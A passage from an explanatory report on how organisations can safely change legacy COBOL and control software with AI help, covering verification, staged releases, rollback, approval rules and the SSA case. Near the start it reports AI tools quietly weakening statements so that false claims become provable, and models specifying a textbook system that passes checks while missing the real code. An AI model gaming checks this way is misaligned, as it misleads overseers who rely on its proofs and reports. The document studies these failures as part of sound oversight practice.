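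### Statements that are proved but don't mean what people intended

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the specification and the model become the hard parts. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with both, but they cite several recent studies in support.

In one study, researchers gave an AI tool a false piece of algebra to express in Lean: if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51. The right answer is 45. The tool's version required *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, and in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition can never be met, so the false claim became provable. All the specially trained tools in the study silently altered statements in this way, and the ones that were best at expressing correct statements did it most.

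The equivalent at the pension fund would be a proof that the rewrite preserves the payment of every member "whose start date is on or after 1 April 1991". The statement would be true but would leave out everyone the rewrite affects. Giving a model credit for completing proofs creates an incentive to add such a condition, because narrowing the statement is often easier than finding the bug.

Other figures that Tolmach and Klaus collect suggest that the problem is common. When an agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean, 89.5% passed Lean's checks on form, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. Some of the specifications that models wrote for Rust programs accepted wrong outputs, and others rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

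Models can also describe a program they have read about instead of the one they were given. In one benchmark, Claude was asked to specify how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. It returned more or less the specification from the research paper on which Etcd's method is based, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Specifications by leading models in that benchmark scored nearly 100% for form but about 46% for matching the real code. A pension fund faces the same risk, because its own program probably resembles a textbook pension program except in the details that matter.

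Staff can catch some of these errors without learning to read formal statements. They can pick real members, including one from scheme 47, one from 1985 and one without a start date, and have software check that the statement's conditions cover each of them. They can also replace the new version with one they know is wrong, such as the rewrite that rounds pre-1991 increases. If the proof still succeeds, either the statement is too weak or the model leaves out rounding. Neither check will catch a fault that nobody thinks of, but both take almost no effort.

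### How far published proofs reach

Work on C has gone furthest, though mostly on small programs. Kim and colleagues restrict their method to programs with a single public function, apart from a case study of a small image compression library. *Heimdall* (2026), which translates small programs that run inside the Linux kernel into Rust, also requires a formal equivalence check before it accepts a translation. Leip describes what may be the first published proof to cover an ordinary x86 program on Linux from start to finish. The Substack essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treats codebases under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk targets. By comparison, the financial company whose business rules an AI tool extracted had 3.4 million lines of COBOL and PL/I.

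Industrial controllers are in some ways better suited to proof. Because a PLC repeats one short cycle, a tool called a model checker can often explore every state the program can reach. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has used its own tool, PLCverif, in production since 2019, according to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026). Engineers fill in a template for a requirement, such as that a pump never runs while its inlet valve is closed, and the tool searches for a case where the program violates it. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) extends this checking to more of the standard controller languages.

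These tools mostly check a program against a requirement rather than compare two versions of it. That suits plants with written safety rules, and many plants have them because the rules describe machinery that people can still inspect. But the verifier first has to translate the control program into its own language, and that translation can be wrong. *K-ESBMC* (2026) provides a precise definition of ladder diagrams, a graphical controller language, that researchers can use to check the verifier's translations. A proof about the program still can't rule out mechanical faults, such as a sticking valve.

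Verification is much less advanced for COBOL. In 2025, Froimovich and colleagues at IBM called it infeasible to verify that a Java translation preserves everything the COBOL program does. Blain's results, from more than a year later, show that much work remains.

| Blain's COBOL programs | Number |
|---|---|
| In the benchmark | 2,345 |
| With at least one output the system can model | 782 |
| Proved equivalent | 606 |
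| Proved, and written by somebody else | 153 |
| Proved, written by somebody else, and with a proved output that depends on a varying input | 14 |

Most of the 606 programs take no input, so they do the same thing every time and one run of each would have tested it completely. Blain also tried the system on two public collections of business software containing 75 programs in total. It could not model any complete program, and it modelled only one of their 712 paragraphs, which contained a single statement. The obstacles included database queries, text fields, mainframe transaction services and GO TO statements. The system also doesn't handle packed decimal, so it couldn't read the fund's payment file. Blain declares a financial interest in the system, which makes these unfavourable results more credible.

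This is one small tool, and AI agents that can write 180 million lines of proof could probably help build a much better model of COBOL. Working on compiled programs would avoid some of the difficulty, but the published models describe RISC-V and x86 processors running Linux. A mainframe version would need a model of IBM's processors, operating system and transaction software, tested against real machines. None of the work described here covers a whole mainframe application or a whole control system with its attached equipment.

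The fund could still prove something useful today about the increase paragraph. It has no loops, files or database calls, and its arithmetic can be done in whole pence, so a solver could compare the two versions in seconds if the model included the rounding. The proof would hold only as long as the rest of the job passes the paragraph values within the stated limits. It would not cover the restart after a failure, how the bank reads the file, or the spreadsheet in accounts.

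## How should a change be released so that a missed error can be undone?

Testing can't remove all doubt about the pension fund's new monthly job, but a staged release limits the harm a missed error can do. The new version first handles a small part of the live work, staff check the results, and its share grows only if they find nothing wrong. If they find a problem, they return to the old version, which is called a rollback. Because a staged release runs on real people's pensions, it shouldn't replace tests that the fund could have done first.

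### The first 50,000 payments

The fund should release changes one at a time, just as it tests them. If it releases the tidier increase paragraph separately from the 3.1% rate and the paragraph turns out to be faulty, it can withdraw the paragraph without undoing the new rate.

Staff limit the first release by splitting the member file. The new version pays 50,000 members, the old version pays the other 4,950,000, and a small program joins the two payment files into one for the bank. Splitting the file can cause errors, because a member could be put in both parts and paid twice, or left out and not paid. Staff should check that the parts add up to the full membership and that no member number appears in both.

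If a fault affects 1 in 1,000 members, a full release would give 5,000 people the wrong payment. Releasing to the first group alone would limit that to about 50 people, whom the pensions office could phone in a day or two.

Like a random test sample, the first group to receive a change can easily miss rare faults. A fault that affects 1 in 2 million members has only about a 2.5% chance of appearing among 50,000 payments, so a first release without errors is weak evidence that no such fault exists. Even a second group of 500,000 would have less than a one in four chance of revealing it. The fund can add members from the special cases it knows about, as in its tests, and ask for volunteers, perhaps its own retired staff, to join the group and check their payments.

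Scheduling the release is harder than the arithmetic, because the increase paragraph may run only in April. The fund could use the new version for 50,000 members this April and for everybody next April, which takes a year. Or it could pay members in groups on successive days in April, which is quicker but may not leave time for the first complaints to arrive.

### Expected totals and stopping rules

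The cheapest safeguard is probably to leave a gap between producing the payment file and sending it. If the job runs three days before the bank's deadline, staff can check the file before sending it, when a mistake takes only time to fix.

Software should compare the file with expected figures that don't come from the new version, such as the number of payments, the total and the amount for each scheme. If the average pension is £600, for example, the first group should receive about £30 million. If the new version misplaces the decimal point, the total will be wrong by a factor of ten, which is an obvious error.

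The rounding error would not show up in the same total. Half of the group's 200 or so pre-1991 members would get an extra penny, which adds about £1, and no forecast of £30 million is that accurate. To catch errors this small, the fund can keep running the old version in the background for the same members, like a parallel run with the roles reversed, and compare individual payments.

The fund should also decide in advance what will make it stop:

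- If the number of payments is wrong by even one, nobody sends the file.
- If the total is more than 0.1% from the forecast, the file waits until finance staff can explain why.
- If any payment differs from the old version's in a way the change didn't intend, the file waits.
- If staff haven't finished the checks by noon on deadline day, the old version's file goes to the bank.

Without the last rule, people under pressure would find it easiest to send the new file and hope it is correct. Written rules also make it harder for people who have worked on the project for a year to explain away a warning.

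### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of a faulty release on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied. The findings describe human mistakes and do not involve AI.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight was adding code to it for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed, and it reused the yes/no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg would no longer stop once an order was complete, because in 2005 Knight had moved the counter it relied on without testing Power Peg again.

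From 27 July, Knight copied the new code to its servers a few at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. Copying the code in stages couldn't test how each server would handle the trading programme's orders, because the programme didn't start until 1 August. That morning the missed server ran Power Peg and, without a working counter, kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades.

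Several simple safeguards were missing. A second technician could have noticed the missed server. Software that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have raised an alarm almost at once, since each customer order led to nearly 19,000 trades on average. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but the emails weren't meant as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

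Knight also had no rule about when to disconnect from the market, so its staff looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have avoided almost 90% of them.

Knight's attempted rollback made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, but incoming orders still carried the reused setting, so those servers started running Power Peg too. A rollback therefore has to restore a combination of program, settings and data that worked before, and staff need to have tried it on a copy of the system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

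### What a rollback can't restore

The pension fund might be able to put the old program back in minutes, but restoring the records is harder. If the new version has widened the amount field from four bytes to five and rewritten the member file, the old program can't read that file. The fund can restore a copy from before the release, but that would erase every change of address or bank account made since then, and staff could re-enter those changes only if they had a log of them.

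The fund can avoid this by releasing such a change in two steps. The first version can read both layouts but still writes the old one, and the second version writes the new one. If the second version fails, the fund can go back to the first, which can read whatever the second wrote.

No rollback can undo what has happened outside the system. If the fund pays 50 people their pension twice, it can ask for the money back, but some will have spent it. Someone who receives nothing may miss a rent payment, and a late pension with an apology won't fully repair that. The fund also can't take back a letter that reveals one member's details to another. It can only compensate these people, and to do that it has to know who they are, so it should record which version of the system calculated each payment.

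The strictest checks belong just before the first step that nobody can reverse. For the monthly job, that step is sending the file to the bank.

### TSB, 2018

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, took an irreversible step of this kind when it moved from computer systems run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform built by its parent company, Sabadell. It made most of the move over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the UK's two main bank regulators, describes what went wrong in its *Final Notice* (2022). Again, AI was not among the causes.

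The data arrived intact, so checking only the records would have found nothing wrong. But online, mobile and telephone banking failed for many customers, and all 550 branches had problems. Lunn (2019), in *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown*, reports that up to 1.9 million customers couldn't bank online, some for weeks, and that the failure cost TSB £330 million. According to MoneyAge's *TSB fined £48.7m for operational risk management failure*, normal service returned only in December. The Bank of England lists the two regulators' fines, which total £48.65 million.

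The first missing safeguard was a small initial group of customers in which TSB could have discovered a problem before moving the rest. TSB had real reasons for moving nearly everyone at once. Running two platforms with different owners would have been difficult and expensive, TSB believed Lloyds would resist, and customers might not have been able to see all their accounts in one place.

TSB also had no way to roll back. It had to give up its right to keep using the Lloyds systems before it could move, and Lloyds would disable them soon afterwards. The Prudential Regulation Authority concludes that going back was essentially impossible. TSB's board had discussed the danger of ending up without a working system as early as December 2015.

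That left TSB relying on its tests and its ability to recover, and both were weak. The new platform's two data centres were supposed to share the work, but TSB tested only one under realistic load. Its IT staff considered this a technical matter and never took it to the committee responsible for testing. Errors in how the two centres worked together later cut off customers who were using the app or website. TSB and its suppliers also hadn't adequately rehearsed recovering from a failure on this scale.

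TSB had released some functions early, including its mobile app and cash machines. Some of these releases led to outages or slow recovery, but TSB expected such problems to fade as the platform matured. A stopping rule might have forced TSB to take them more seriously. But even a smooth early release of one function wouldn't have shown what happens when millions of customers use everything at once. Computer Weekly quotes the law firm Slaughter and May's finding that the platform "was not ready to support TSB's full customer base".

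### Keeping the service going without the model

A manual fallback keeps the essential service going when neither version works. The pension fund couldn't make 5 million payments by hand, but it could send the bank last month's file again, after removing members who have died, and correct the differences later. If this happened in April, a member on £1,234.56 would still receive that amount and would wait a month for the 2.5% increase of £30.86. The pensions office would have to pay new members and urgent cases individually. The bank must agree to this beforehand, because its software may reject a repeated file as a duplicate.

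A model can help during a failure, for instance by searching logs, but the network fault that stopped the job may also cut off staff access to it. If the model misread the old program when it wrote the change, the same mistake may lead it to misdiagnose the failure. Each safeguard therefore needs specific people who can carry it out without the model.

| Safeguard | Who must manage without the model | What they must be able to do |
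|---|---|---|
| Small change | The approver | List what the release contains and refuse anything extra |
| First group | Operations staff | Split the member file, join the payment files and check that nobody is missing or duplicated |
| Expected totals | Finance staff | Calculate the totals from their own records |
| Stopping | The manager on duty | Hold the file back without asking anyone's permission |
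| Rollback | At least two operations staff | Restore the program, settings and records from instructions they have practised |
| Manual fallback | The pensions office and a contact at the bank | Repeat last month's payments and pay urgent cases |

An operator that has lost its COBOL experts can still prepare for all of these tasks, because none of them requires knowing why scheme 47 is exempt. It can test its preparation by holding a practice day on a copy of the system with the model switched off.

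### Control systems

A power station with only one turbine can't try a new control program on a small fraction of its machines first. Two versions can't share control of a valve either, because each would respond to the effects of the other's commands. Restoring the old program also doesn't return the machinery to its earlier state. It won't empty a tank that the new program overfilled, or repair bearings that were damaged when a pump ran dry.

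Engineers can let the new program read the real sensors with its outputs disconnected, and compare its commands with the old program's. This comparison is less informative than the one at the pension fund, because the sensors show how the plant responds to the old program. Once the commands differ, the engineers can no longer see how the plant would have responded to the new one.

A simulator can fill that gap by calculating the plant's response. Engineers can connect the real controller to it and test failures they would never cause in the real plant, such as a jammed valve or a dead sensor. However, a simulator includes only behaviour that somebody knew about. For example, the old program might wait two seconds before starting a pump because the real inlet valve is slow to open. If the simulated valve opens instantly, a new version without the wait will pass every test.

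The first live use therefore often has to wait for a planned outage. Staff can check each signal with the machinery disconnected, then restart slowly with somebody ready to take manual control. The emergency stop should work even if the new program fails. Outages may be many months apart, so engineers also need enough time during each one to restore the old program if necessary. An operator with forty similar pumping stations has an easier choice because it can start with one, although stations that were identical thirty years ago may now differ.

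### The risk of waiting

These precautions take time, and sometimes the old version is more dangerous than the new one. On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by more than 70% of websites by some estimates, released emergency fixes for two flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, the flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

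A PHP developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team worked out several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation now calls the delay a structural failure, though the delay was easier to defend at the time because nobody had found a practical way to exploit the flaw.

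AI-assisted audits changed that. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the underlying flaw the same day. The maintainers then had ten weeks to prepare a fix in private.

Website operators had hardly any time to react. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that rumours and a video Calif had published by mistake spread details online, so the maintainers brought the release forward by a day. A fix also helps attackers, who can compare it with the old code to find the flaw. OpenAI said AI had found the problem before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). But Amazon traced an attempted attack to 17 October, before the release, according to a statement quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026).

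Suppose the pension fund has a PHP website where members can change their bank details. On 21 October, it has three options.

| Option | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Patch at once | Closes the known flaw | The patch may break the website or be incomplete |
| Isolate the website | Attackers can't reach it while the fund tests the patch | Members lose the service and have to phone |
| Wait and test | The website stays available | An attacker may get in first |

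Suppose a week of testing would cut the chance of the patch breaking the website from 5% to 1%, and each day without the patch carries a 1% chance of a break-in. Waiting would then reduce the risk of an outage by 4 percentage points but add a nearly 7% risk of a criminal reaching members' bank details. The fund should patch first and finish testing afterwards, because it can repair a broken website but can't take back stolen data.

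Isolation may be even better if the fund can manage without the website for a day. Hundreds of sites went offline on 21 October. Some administrators tried partial isolation, such as blocking file uploads, but Tsai also quotes a PHP developer, Gina Peter Banyard, as saying that "the only mitigation is patching / upgrading PHP". The fund couldn't isolate its payment job from the bank for long during the week pensions are due.

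Later events support both caution and speed. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the November patches addressed an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, so operators who had acted at once had to patch again. But *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) describes another flaw that became public two days after the October release and had no official fix for about four weeks. During those weeks, operators could only isolate their systems, improvise or wait.

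It's also unclear how much harm the rush prevented. In late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described limited attacks. By 19 November, Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) called the flaws "widely exploited". In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Operators had to decide on the first day, before any of this was available.

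For the monthly pension job, the same reasoning usually favours waiting. If outsiders can't reach the job, leaving a known flaw in place for a few more weeks adds little risk, but a hasty patch could cause wrong payments that nobody can fully reverse.

The choice is hardest for operators of old software. The official PHP fixes cover only version 8.2 and later, and Greig reports that at least 758,000 internet addresses were running versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get a patch. An operator of an unsupported version could ask a model to adapt the fix, but its staff might then have only a few hours to approve a change they don't understand.

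## Who may approve a change that nobody on staff can explain?

A named person at the pension fund has to sign for the model's new increase paragraph before it goes into live use. By signing, that person takes responsibility for the result, confirms that the evidence exists and concerns the exact version the fund is about to release, and accepts any remaining risk on the fund's behalf.

Much of the approver's job doesn't require knowing COBOL. To accept a risk, the approver has to know how large the loss could be and have the authority to accept it. If a fault made the fund pay the first 50,000 members twice, the overpayment would be £30 million. A maintenance manager who can authorise £100,000 of spending shouldn't accept that risk alone, however well they know the code. Members bear part of the risk but have no say in the decision, so the approver should be senior enough to delay the release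 and authorise the cost of correcting mistakes.

### Must somebody understand the change?

One view is that somebody on staff must understand a change before anyone approves it. The best argument is that tests and proofs check only what people thought to specify, whereas someone who understands the change may notice a problem they missed. The fund must also be able to tell a member why their pension rose by £10 instead of £30, and saying that the tests passed doesn't explain that. Each time the fund waives the requirement, it adds code that nobody can explain, which makes the requirement harder to meet next time.

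But a strict version would block nearly every change. Nobody at the fund can fully explain the old paragraph either, so even next year's rate would have to wait. The requirement is also easy to meet on paper, because a manager with a deadline can usually find someone willing to say they understand. The fund could make understanding harder to fake by first asking that person to predict some members' payments.

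Another view is that strong independent evidence can replace understanding. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing exactly how they worked, because they saw that patients slept through surgery and woke up. If a rewrite is supposed to change nothing, a year's replay for all 5 million members plus an equivalence proof probably gives the fund better evidence than an hour's reading by a good COBOL programmer.

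A replay gives the approver weaker evidence than a surgeon gets. The surgeon can see whether the patient woke up, but a replay shows only that the new program agrees with the old one, which may have been underpaying scheme 47 for thirty years. Deciding how much evidence is enough also takes some understanding. And the evidence may be less independent than it looks, because the same model may have written the change, the tests, the comparison script and the summary.

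The cautious alternative is to wait until staff have rebuilt the knowledge. The old program still pays everybody, and the fund can tidy the code in any year, whereas it can't fully reverse a missed pension payment. This is a good argument against optional changes, but a much weaker one when the law sets a new rate from April or an attacker is exploiting a known flaw. Some knowledge also won't come back. For example, the only copy of scheme 47's contract may have gone to landfill in 1996. Because the fund will otherwise keep losing knowledge, waiting makes sense only if somebody has the job of rebuilding it, with a budget and a deadline.

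The right answer seems to depend on the change. For next year's rate, the fund can insist that somebody on staff understand the change, because its smallest version is two edited numbers. For the tidier paragraph, the fund can rely mostly on evidence, because the old program supplies the right answers to test against. Removing scheme 47's exemption should wait, because no test can show whether those members are entitled to more. In all three cases, somebody on staff still has to understand who would be paid wrongly if the change were wrong, and how the fund would notice and stop the errors.

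### What existing rules ask for

Rules for electricity, nuclear power and AI mostly require evidence and a responsible person. Some come closer than others to requiring that someone understand the change.

| Rule | What operators must test or assess | What they must record or approve | Must a person understand the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP-010, for the North American electric grid | Whether security controls still work after a change; for the highest-impact systems, also a test beforehand where feasible | Authorisation and documentation of each departure from the recorded configuration | Not explicitly |
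| 10 CFR 50.59, for US nuclear plants | Whether the change meets any of eight criteria about accidents, malfunctions and safety analysis | A written evaluation with reasons; the regulator's prior approval if any criterion is met | In effect yes, as far as failures and their consequences go |
| Guidance from CISA and partner agencies, December 2025, on AI in industrial control | The AI system, before it affects live equipment | Clear responsibility, with people keeping control of safety decisions | It recommends understanding the AI, but it is voluntary |
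| EU AI Act, for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Technical documentation, logs and human oversight | Overseers must understand the AI's abilities and limits |

The grid standard comes from NERC, the body that sets reliability rules for North American power systems. Version 4 took effect in October 2022, and in September 2025 the US energy regulator proposed approving a version 5 better suited to virtual machines. Version 4 includes custom software in a system's recorded configuration, so replacing a control program on a covered system counts as a change. But the required tests concern security controls such as passwords and open network ports. A new program that opened the wrong circuit breaker could pass all of them, so an operator would need tests beyond the standard to get evidence of how the program behaves.

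The nuclear rule is more demanding because it requires reasons. One criterion is whether the change could make safety equipment malfunction with a result the plant hasn't already analysed. Engineers can't rule that out for a program whose failures they can't describe, however many tests it has passed, so they would have to apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence amendment. This seems a sensible arrangement for other sectors to copy. If the operator can't explain why a change is safe, somebody with more expertise and no deadline of their own decides. The wording may change, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to revise its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. A plant should therefore check the text in force.

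CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and agencies from several other countries wrote guidance on AI that operators build into industrial control systems. Much of it would also apply to a model that only writes the control code. The guidance is voluntary, though, and no regulator will ask operators to show that they followed it.

The EU AI Act imposes binding duties, but they apply to the AI system itself. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that helps write a pump's control program and then has no further role probably isn't a safety component. Neither is the pension fund's COBOL, which is ordinary software whoever wrote it. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them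 to December 2027 at the latest. An operator should confirm which date applies, but on either date the duties would not ensure that anyone at the fund understands the increase paragraph.

### The Social Security Administration

The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to almost 70 million people a month, about 14 times as many as the pension fund. In a June letter to its commissioner, Democratic senators Warren and Wyden (2025) said the agency had more than 60 million lines of COBOL, a figure that comes from testimony in 2016.

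The agency's knowledge of this software was patchy before anyone proposed a rapid rewrite. It began a five-year modernisation plan in 2017. Seven years later, it still had no approved strategy for replacing its legacy systems and no sufficient process for identifying and tracking them, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Legacy Systems Modernization and Movement to Cloud Services* (2024). The agency accepted all eight of the auditors' recommendations. It did have a 20-foot chart of its systems, in minuscule print, which officials taped to a wall in February 2025 for a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), according to Hager's *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (2025). DOGE was the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, then led by Elon Musk. Some officials welcomed the team because they had wanted better technology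 for decades.

Two timetables then became public within about a month. In March 2025, DOGE officials were planning to rebuild the code base within months, according to WIRED's *Senators Warn DOGE’s Social Security Administration Work Could Break Benefits* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly planning to rewrite Social Security Administration’s software* (2025) says the aim was to move the payment software from COBOL to another language. In April, Insurance Journal reported, citing one unnamed person, that the agency planned to use AI to help upgrade its COBOL over three years for about $1 billion. The agency did not comment. The same article says Representative Gerald Connolly passed on a whistleblower's account of a plan to replace the COBOL in weeks or months. These may have been rival plans, or one plan that changed.

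The difference between months and three years matters a great deal for approval because checking the system takes time. If each reviewer can read 1,000 lines a day, reading 60 million lines once takes 60,000 working days. Finishing in six months would need about 460 people who know COBOL, before anyone looked at the new code. A parallel run that includes every yearly event lasts at least a year, so a rewrite finished in months would have had to skip it. Three years leaves time for one such run, but not much time to repeat it.

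Democrats in Congress objected before any release. On 17 April, Democrats on the House Oversight Committee asked the agency's inspector general to investigate whether the plans could disrupt payments. Warren and Wyden supported modernisation but warned that the agency could lose wage histories that no other agency's data could adequately replace. They added that errors in 0.1% of payments would affect almost 70,000 people. The 0.1% error rate was an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows why a pass rate of 99.9% could be a reason to refuse approval.

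The senators' best evidence concerned a misreading of data by Musk and DOGE staff, who had claimed that tens of millions of people over 100 were receiving benefits. According to the letter, those records lacked a date of death. As with the zeros in the pension fund's start dates, a newcomer can read the data but misunderstand what a blank means. The mistake can also spread. *Human–AI Collaboration in the Modernization of COBOL-Based Legacy Systems* (Melo, Polónia and Teixeira, 2025), which recommends combining human and AI work under structured governance, repeats a similar claim about beneficiaries over 150.

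Most of the letter's 11 questions were about people. The senators asked what share of the project's staff had COBOL training or experience, how long they had worked there, whether anyone had changed or deleted program code in 2025, and on whose orders. Those are good questions if approval requires understanding. But the senators didn't ask for test results, a stopping rule or a way to return to the old system, which an experienced team would need as much as an inexperienced one.

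The Social Security Administration has itself since argued against a rapid rewrite, in its budget request for the 2027 fiscal year, *FY27 Limitation on Administrative Expenses*. It defends COBOL as reliable and says that moving a large body of code to another language would bring "enormous destabilization risks". It adds that the old and new systems would have to run in parallel for a long time, because some events happen only once a year. It also praises COBOL's exact decimal arithmetic, but this is a weaker argument, since Java can do it too if programmers choose the right data type. The agency plans to modernise the databases and infrastructure around the COBOL, and describes AI projects for summarising medical evidence, drafting disability decisions and processing forms.

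That is far from the plans reported in 2025, but the request contains no statement that the agency has cancelled them, and the passage appears under a heading about migrating code to modern languages "where appropriate". Officials told Hager that DOGE ignored the overhaul they wanted and went for quick wins, and several of its members later took permanent jobs at the agency. According to the budget request, COBOL still processes more than a trillion dollars of payments a year. None of these accounts shows that anybody replaced the core payment code, with or without AI.

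There has been little outside scrutiny. The inspector general's office issued 14 audit reports between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them an information technology audit, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The number of the office's recommendations that the agency had yet to carry out fell from 265 to 137 in a year, but the total doesn't show whether the eight from 2024 were among those completed. Anderson (2026), in *Written Testimony*, told Congress in June that the office meets with the agency every quarter to discuss AI and that its oversight of AI would grow significantly in the 2027 fiscal year.

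Anderson also reports the agency's estimate that it made $11.3 billion in improper payments in the 2025 fiscal year, including $9.3 billion in overpayments. Anyone approving a change to this system should know that figure, because a new program that added $10 million of errors would raise the total by less than 0.1%, too little for anyone to notice without comparing individual payments.

### An approval record for the pension fund

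The fund can put what its approver needs on one page. If the model has corrected the rounding error in its rewrite, the record might look like this (the names and results are invented).

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Make the increase paragraph easier to maintain. No payment should change. The 3.1% rate is a separate request. |
| Affected rules | Scheme 47's exemption; the PART-B rule for pensions that began before 1 April 1991; the usual 2.5% increase |
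| Evidence from running both versions | Operations staff replayed 12 months, including the April increase, and found no differences in 60 million payments. A contractor wrote the comparison program without using the model. |
| Evidence about rare cases | The pensions office chose 40 members. For the pre-1991 member with £400.30 in PART-B, both versions pay £1,244.56. |
| Proof | The model wrote an equivalence proof for the paragraph, including rounding. Operations staff ran the checker on the release version. |
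| Known gaps | Nobody knows why scheme 47 is exempt. Members with no start date may be getting too little, as before. Staff have tested restarting after a failure at only one point in the run. |
| Stopping rule | Hold the file if any payment differs from the old version's. If the checks aren't finished by noon on deadline day, send the old version's file. |
| Rollback owner | Martin Hale, operations; last practised on 3 February |
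| Approver | Ruth Adeyemi, finance director, for the first 50,000 members only |

The evidence entries name whoever produced each item, because readers might otherwise not notice that a long list of checks all came from one source. Here the model produced only the proof, and a separate program checked it. The approval covers only the first group, so Adeyemi has to look at the results before approving the change for anyone else.

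A hurried author will leave the gaps entry blank. That should worry the approver more than a long entry, since every change to this system has gaps and a blank probably means that nobody looked. The old version has two of the gaps listed here, so those don't count against the change, but the limited restart test does. Adeyemi could reasonably ask for restart tests after failures at several more points, or accept the risk because staff can send the old version's file instead.

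Some findings should lead to refusal whatever the rest of the page contains:

- A payment differs and nobody can explain why, even if the difference is a penny.
- The tests or the proof concern a different version from the one in the release.
- The same model produced the change and all the evidence for it.
- Nobody has practised the rollback, or its owner will be on leave that week.
- The change does more than its stated purpose.
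- The possible loss is larger than the approver has authority to accept.

This change leaves scheme 47's exemption alone, so not knowing why the scheme is exempt isn't a reason to refuse the change. It would be a reason to refuse a change that removed the exemption, however good the tests were. That question would go to the fund's lawyers and trustees, who can decide what the members are entitled to and take responsibility for the decision.

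The record should also show the approver what harm refusing a change would do. The fund can raise the rate without the tidier paragraph, so turning that paragraph down would do almost no harm this year. Turning down the new rate as well would leave nearly 5 million people underpaid in April, so anyone who refuses it has to say what the fund will pay them instead.

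## Does using AI restore an organisation's knowledge or replace it?

A careful approval process could keep the pension fund's payments correct for years without anybody there learning how the monthly job works. Suppose the staff use a model every day for two years and then have to work without it. If they can predict payments and trace faults better than before they had the model, using it has restored some of the fund's knowledge. If they have got worse at these tasks, it has replaced knowledge the fund used to have.

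### Documents and interviews

Anthropic expects AI to restore organisations' knowledge. In its statement on COBOL of 23 February 2026, it says its coding tool can document workflows "that nobody remembers" and give teams enough understanding to modernise their systems in quarters instead of years.

Conffab's recorded talk *COBOL and AI* describes one such project, in which an engineer used Claude to document 2,000 batch jobs in a COBOL system of about 5 million lines. The organisation was handing the system to people with little experience of it. The usage fees were about $2,000, or a dollar a job. Staff can now search the documents, so anyone woken at 2 a.m. by a failed job has a place to start.

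The early documents contained a lot of invented detail, which became rarer as the engineer gave Claude schedules, database structures and other context. Software scored each document and sent weak parts back, and people who knew the system made spot checks. The engineer still advises finding the person who "knows where the bodies are buried". One of the COBOL developers had written plenty of comments, which also helped, so part of what Claude recovered was already written down.

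IBM gives the example of APIS IT, the Croatian public provider, where its tool, Bob, analysed more than 36 batch jobs and a related application. Bob documented a 20-year-old transaction system ten times faster than people could by hand. IBM doesn't explain how staff established that the documentation of the batch jobs was 100% accurate, or whether they looked for omissions. But APIS IT had people who could correct the tool, which is a good reason for operators to document their systems while they still have such experts. Neither account reports whether the people who read the documents learned anything from them.

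A model can also interview the experts. If the pension fund still had its last COBOL programmer, a model that had read the code could ask why one line lacks the word ROUNDED, which a human resources interviewer wouldn't know to ask. *HyperTwin*, a commercial product from Hypercubic, observes mainframe engineers at work, interviews them and then answers their colleagues' questions. *Expert Mind* (2026) proposes something similar for the energy sector, with experts thinking aloud as they solve problems.

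In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), an AI agent questioned simulated employees to reconstruct missing descriptions of database tables. It achieved 94.9% recall, often without reaching the employee who had supplied the information. But the researchers had made sure that the answers existed somewhere in the company, which nobody can guarantee for scheme 47.

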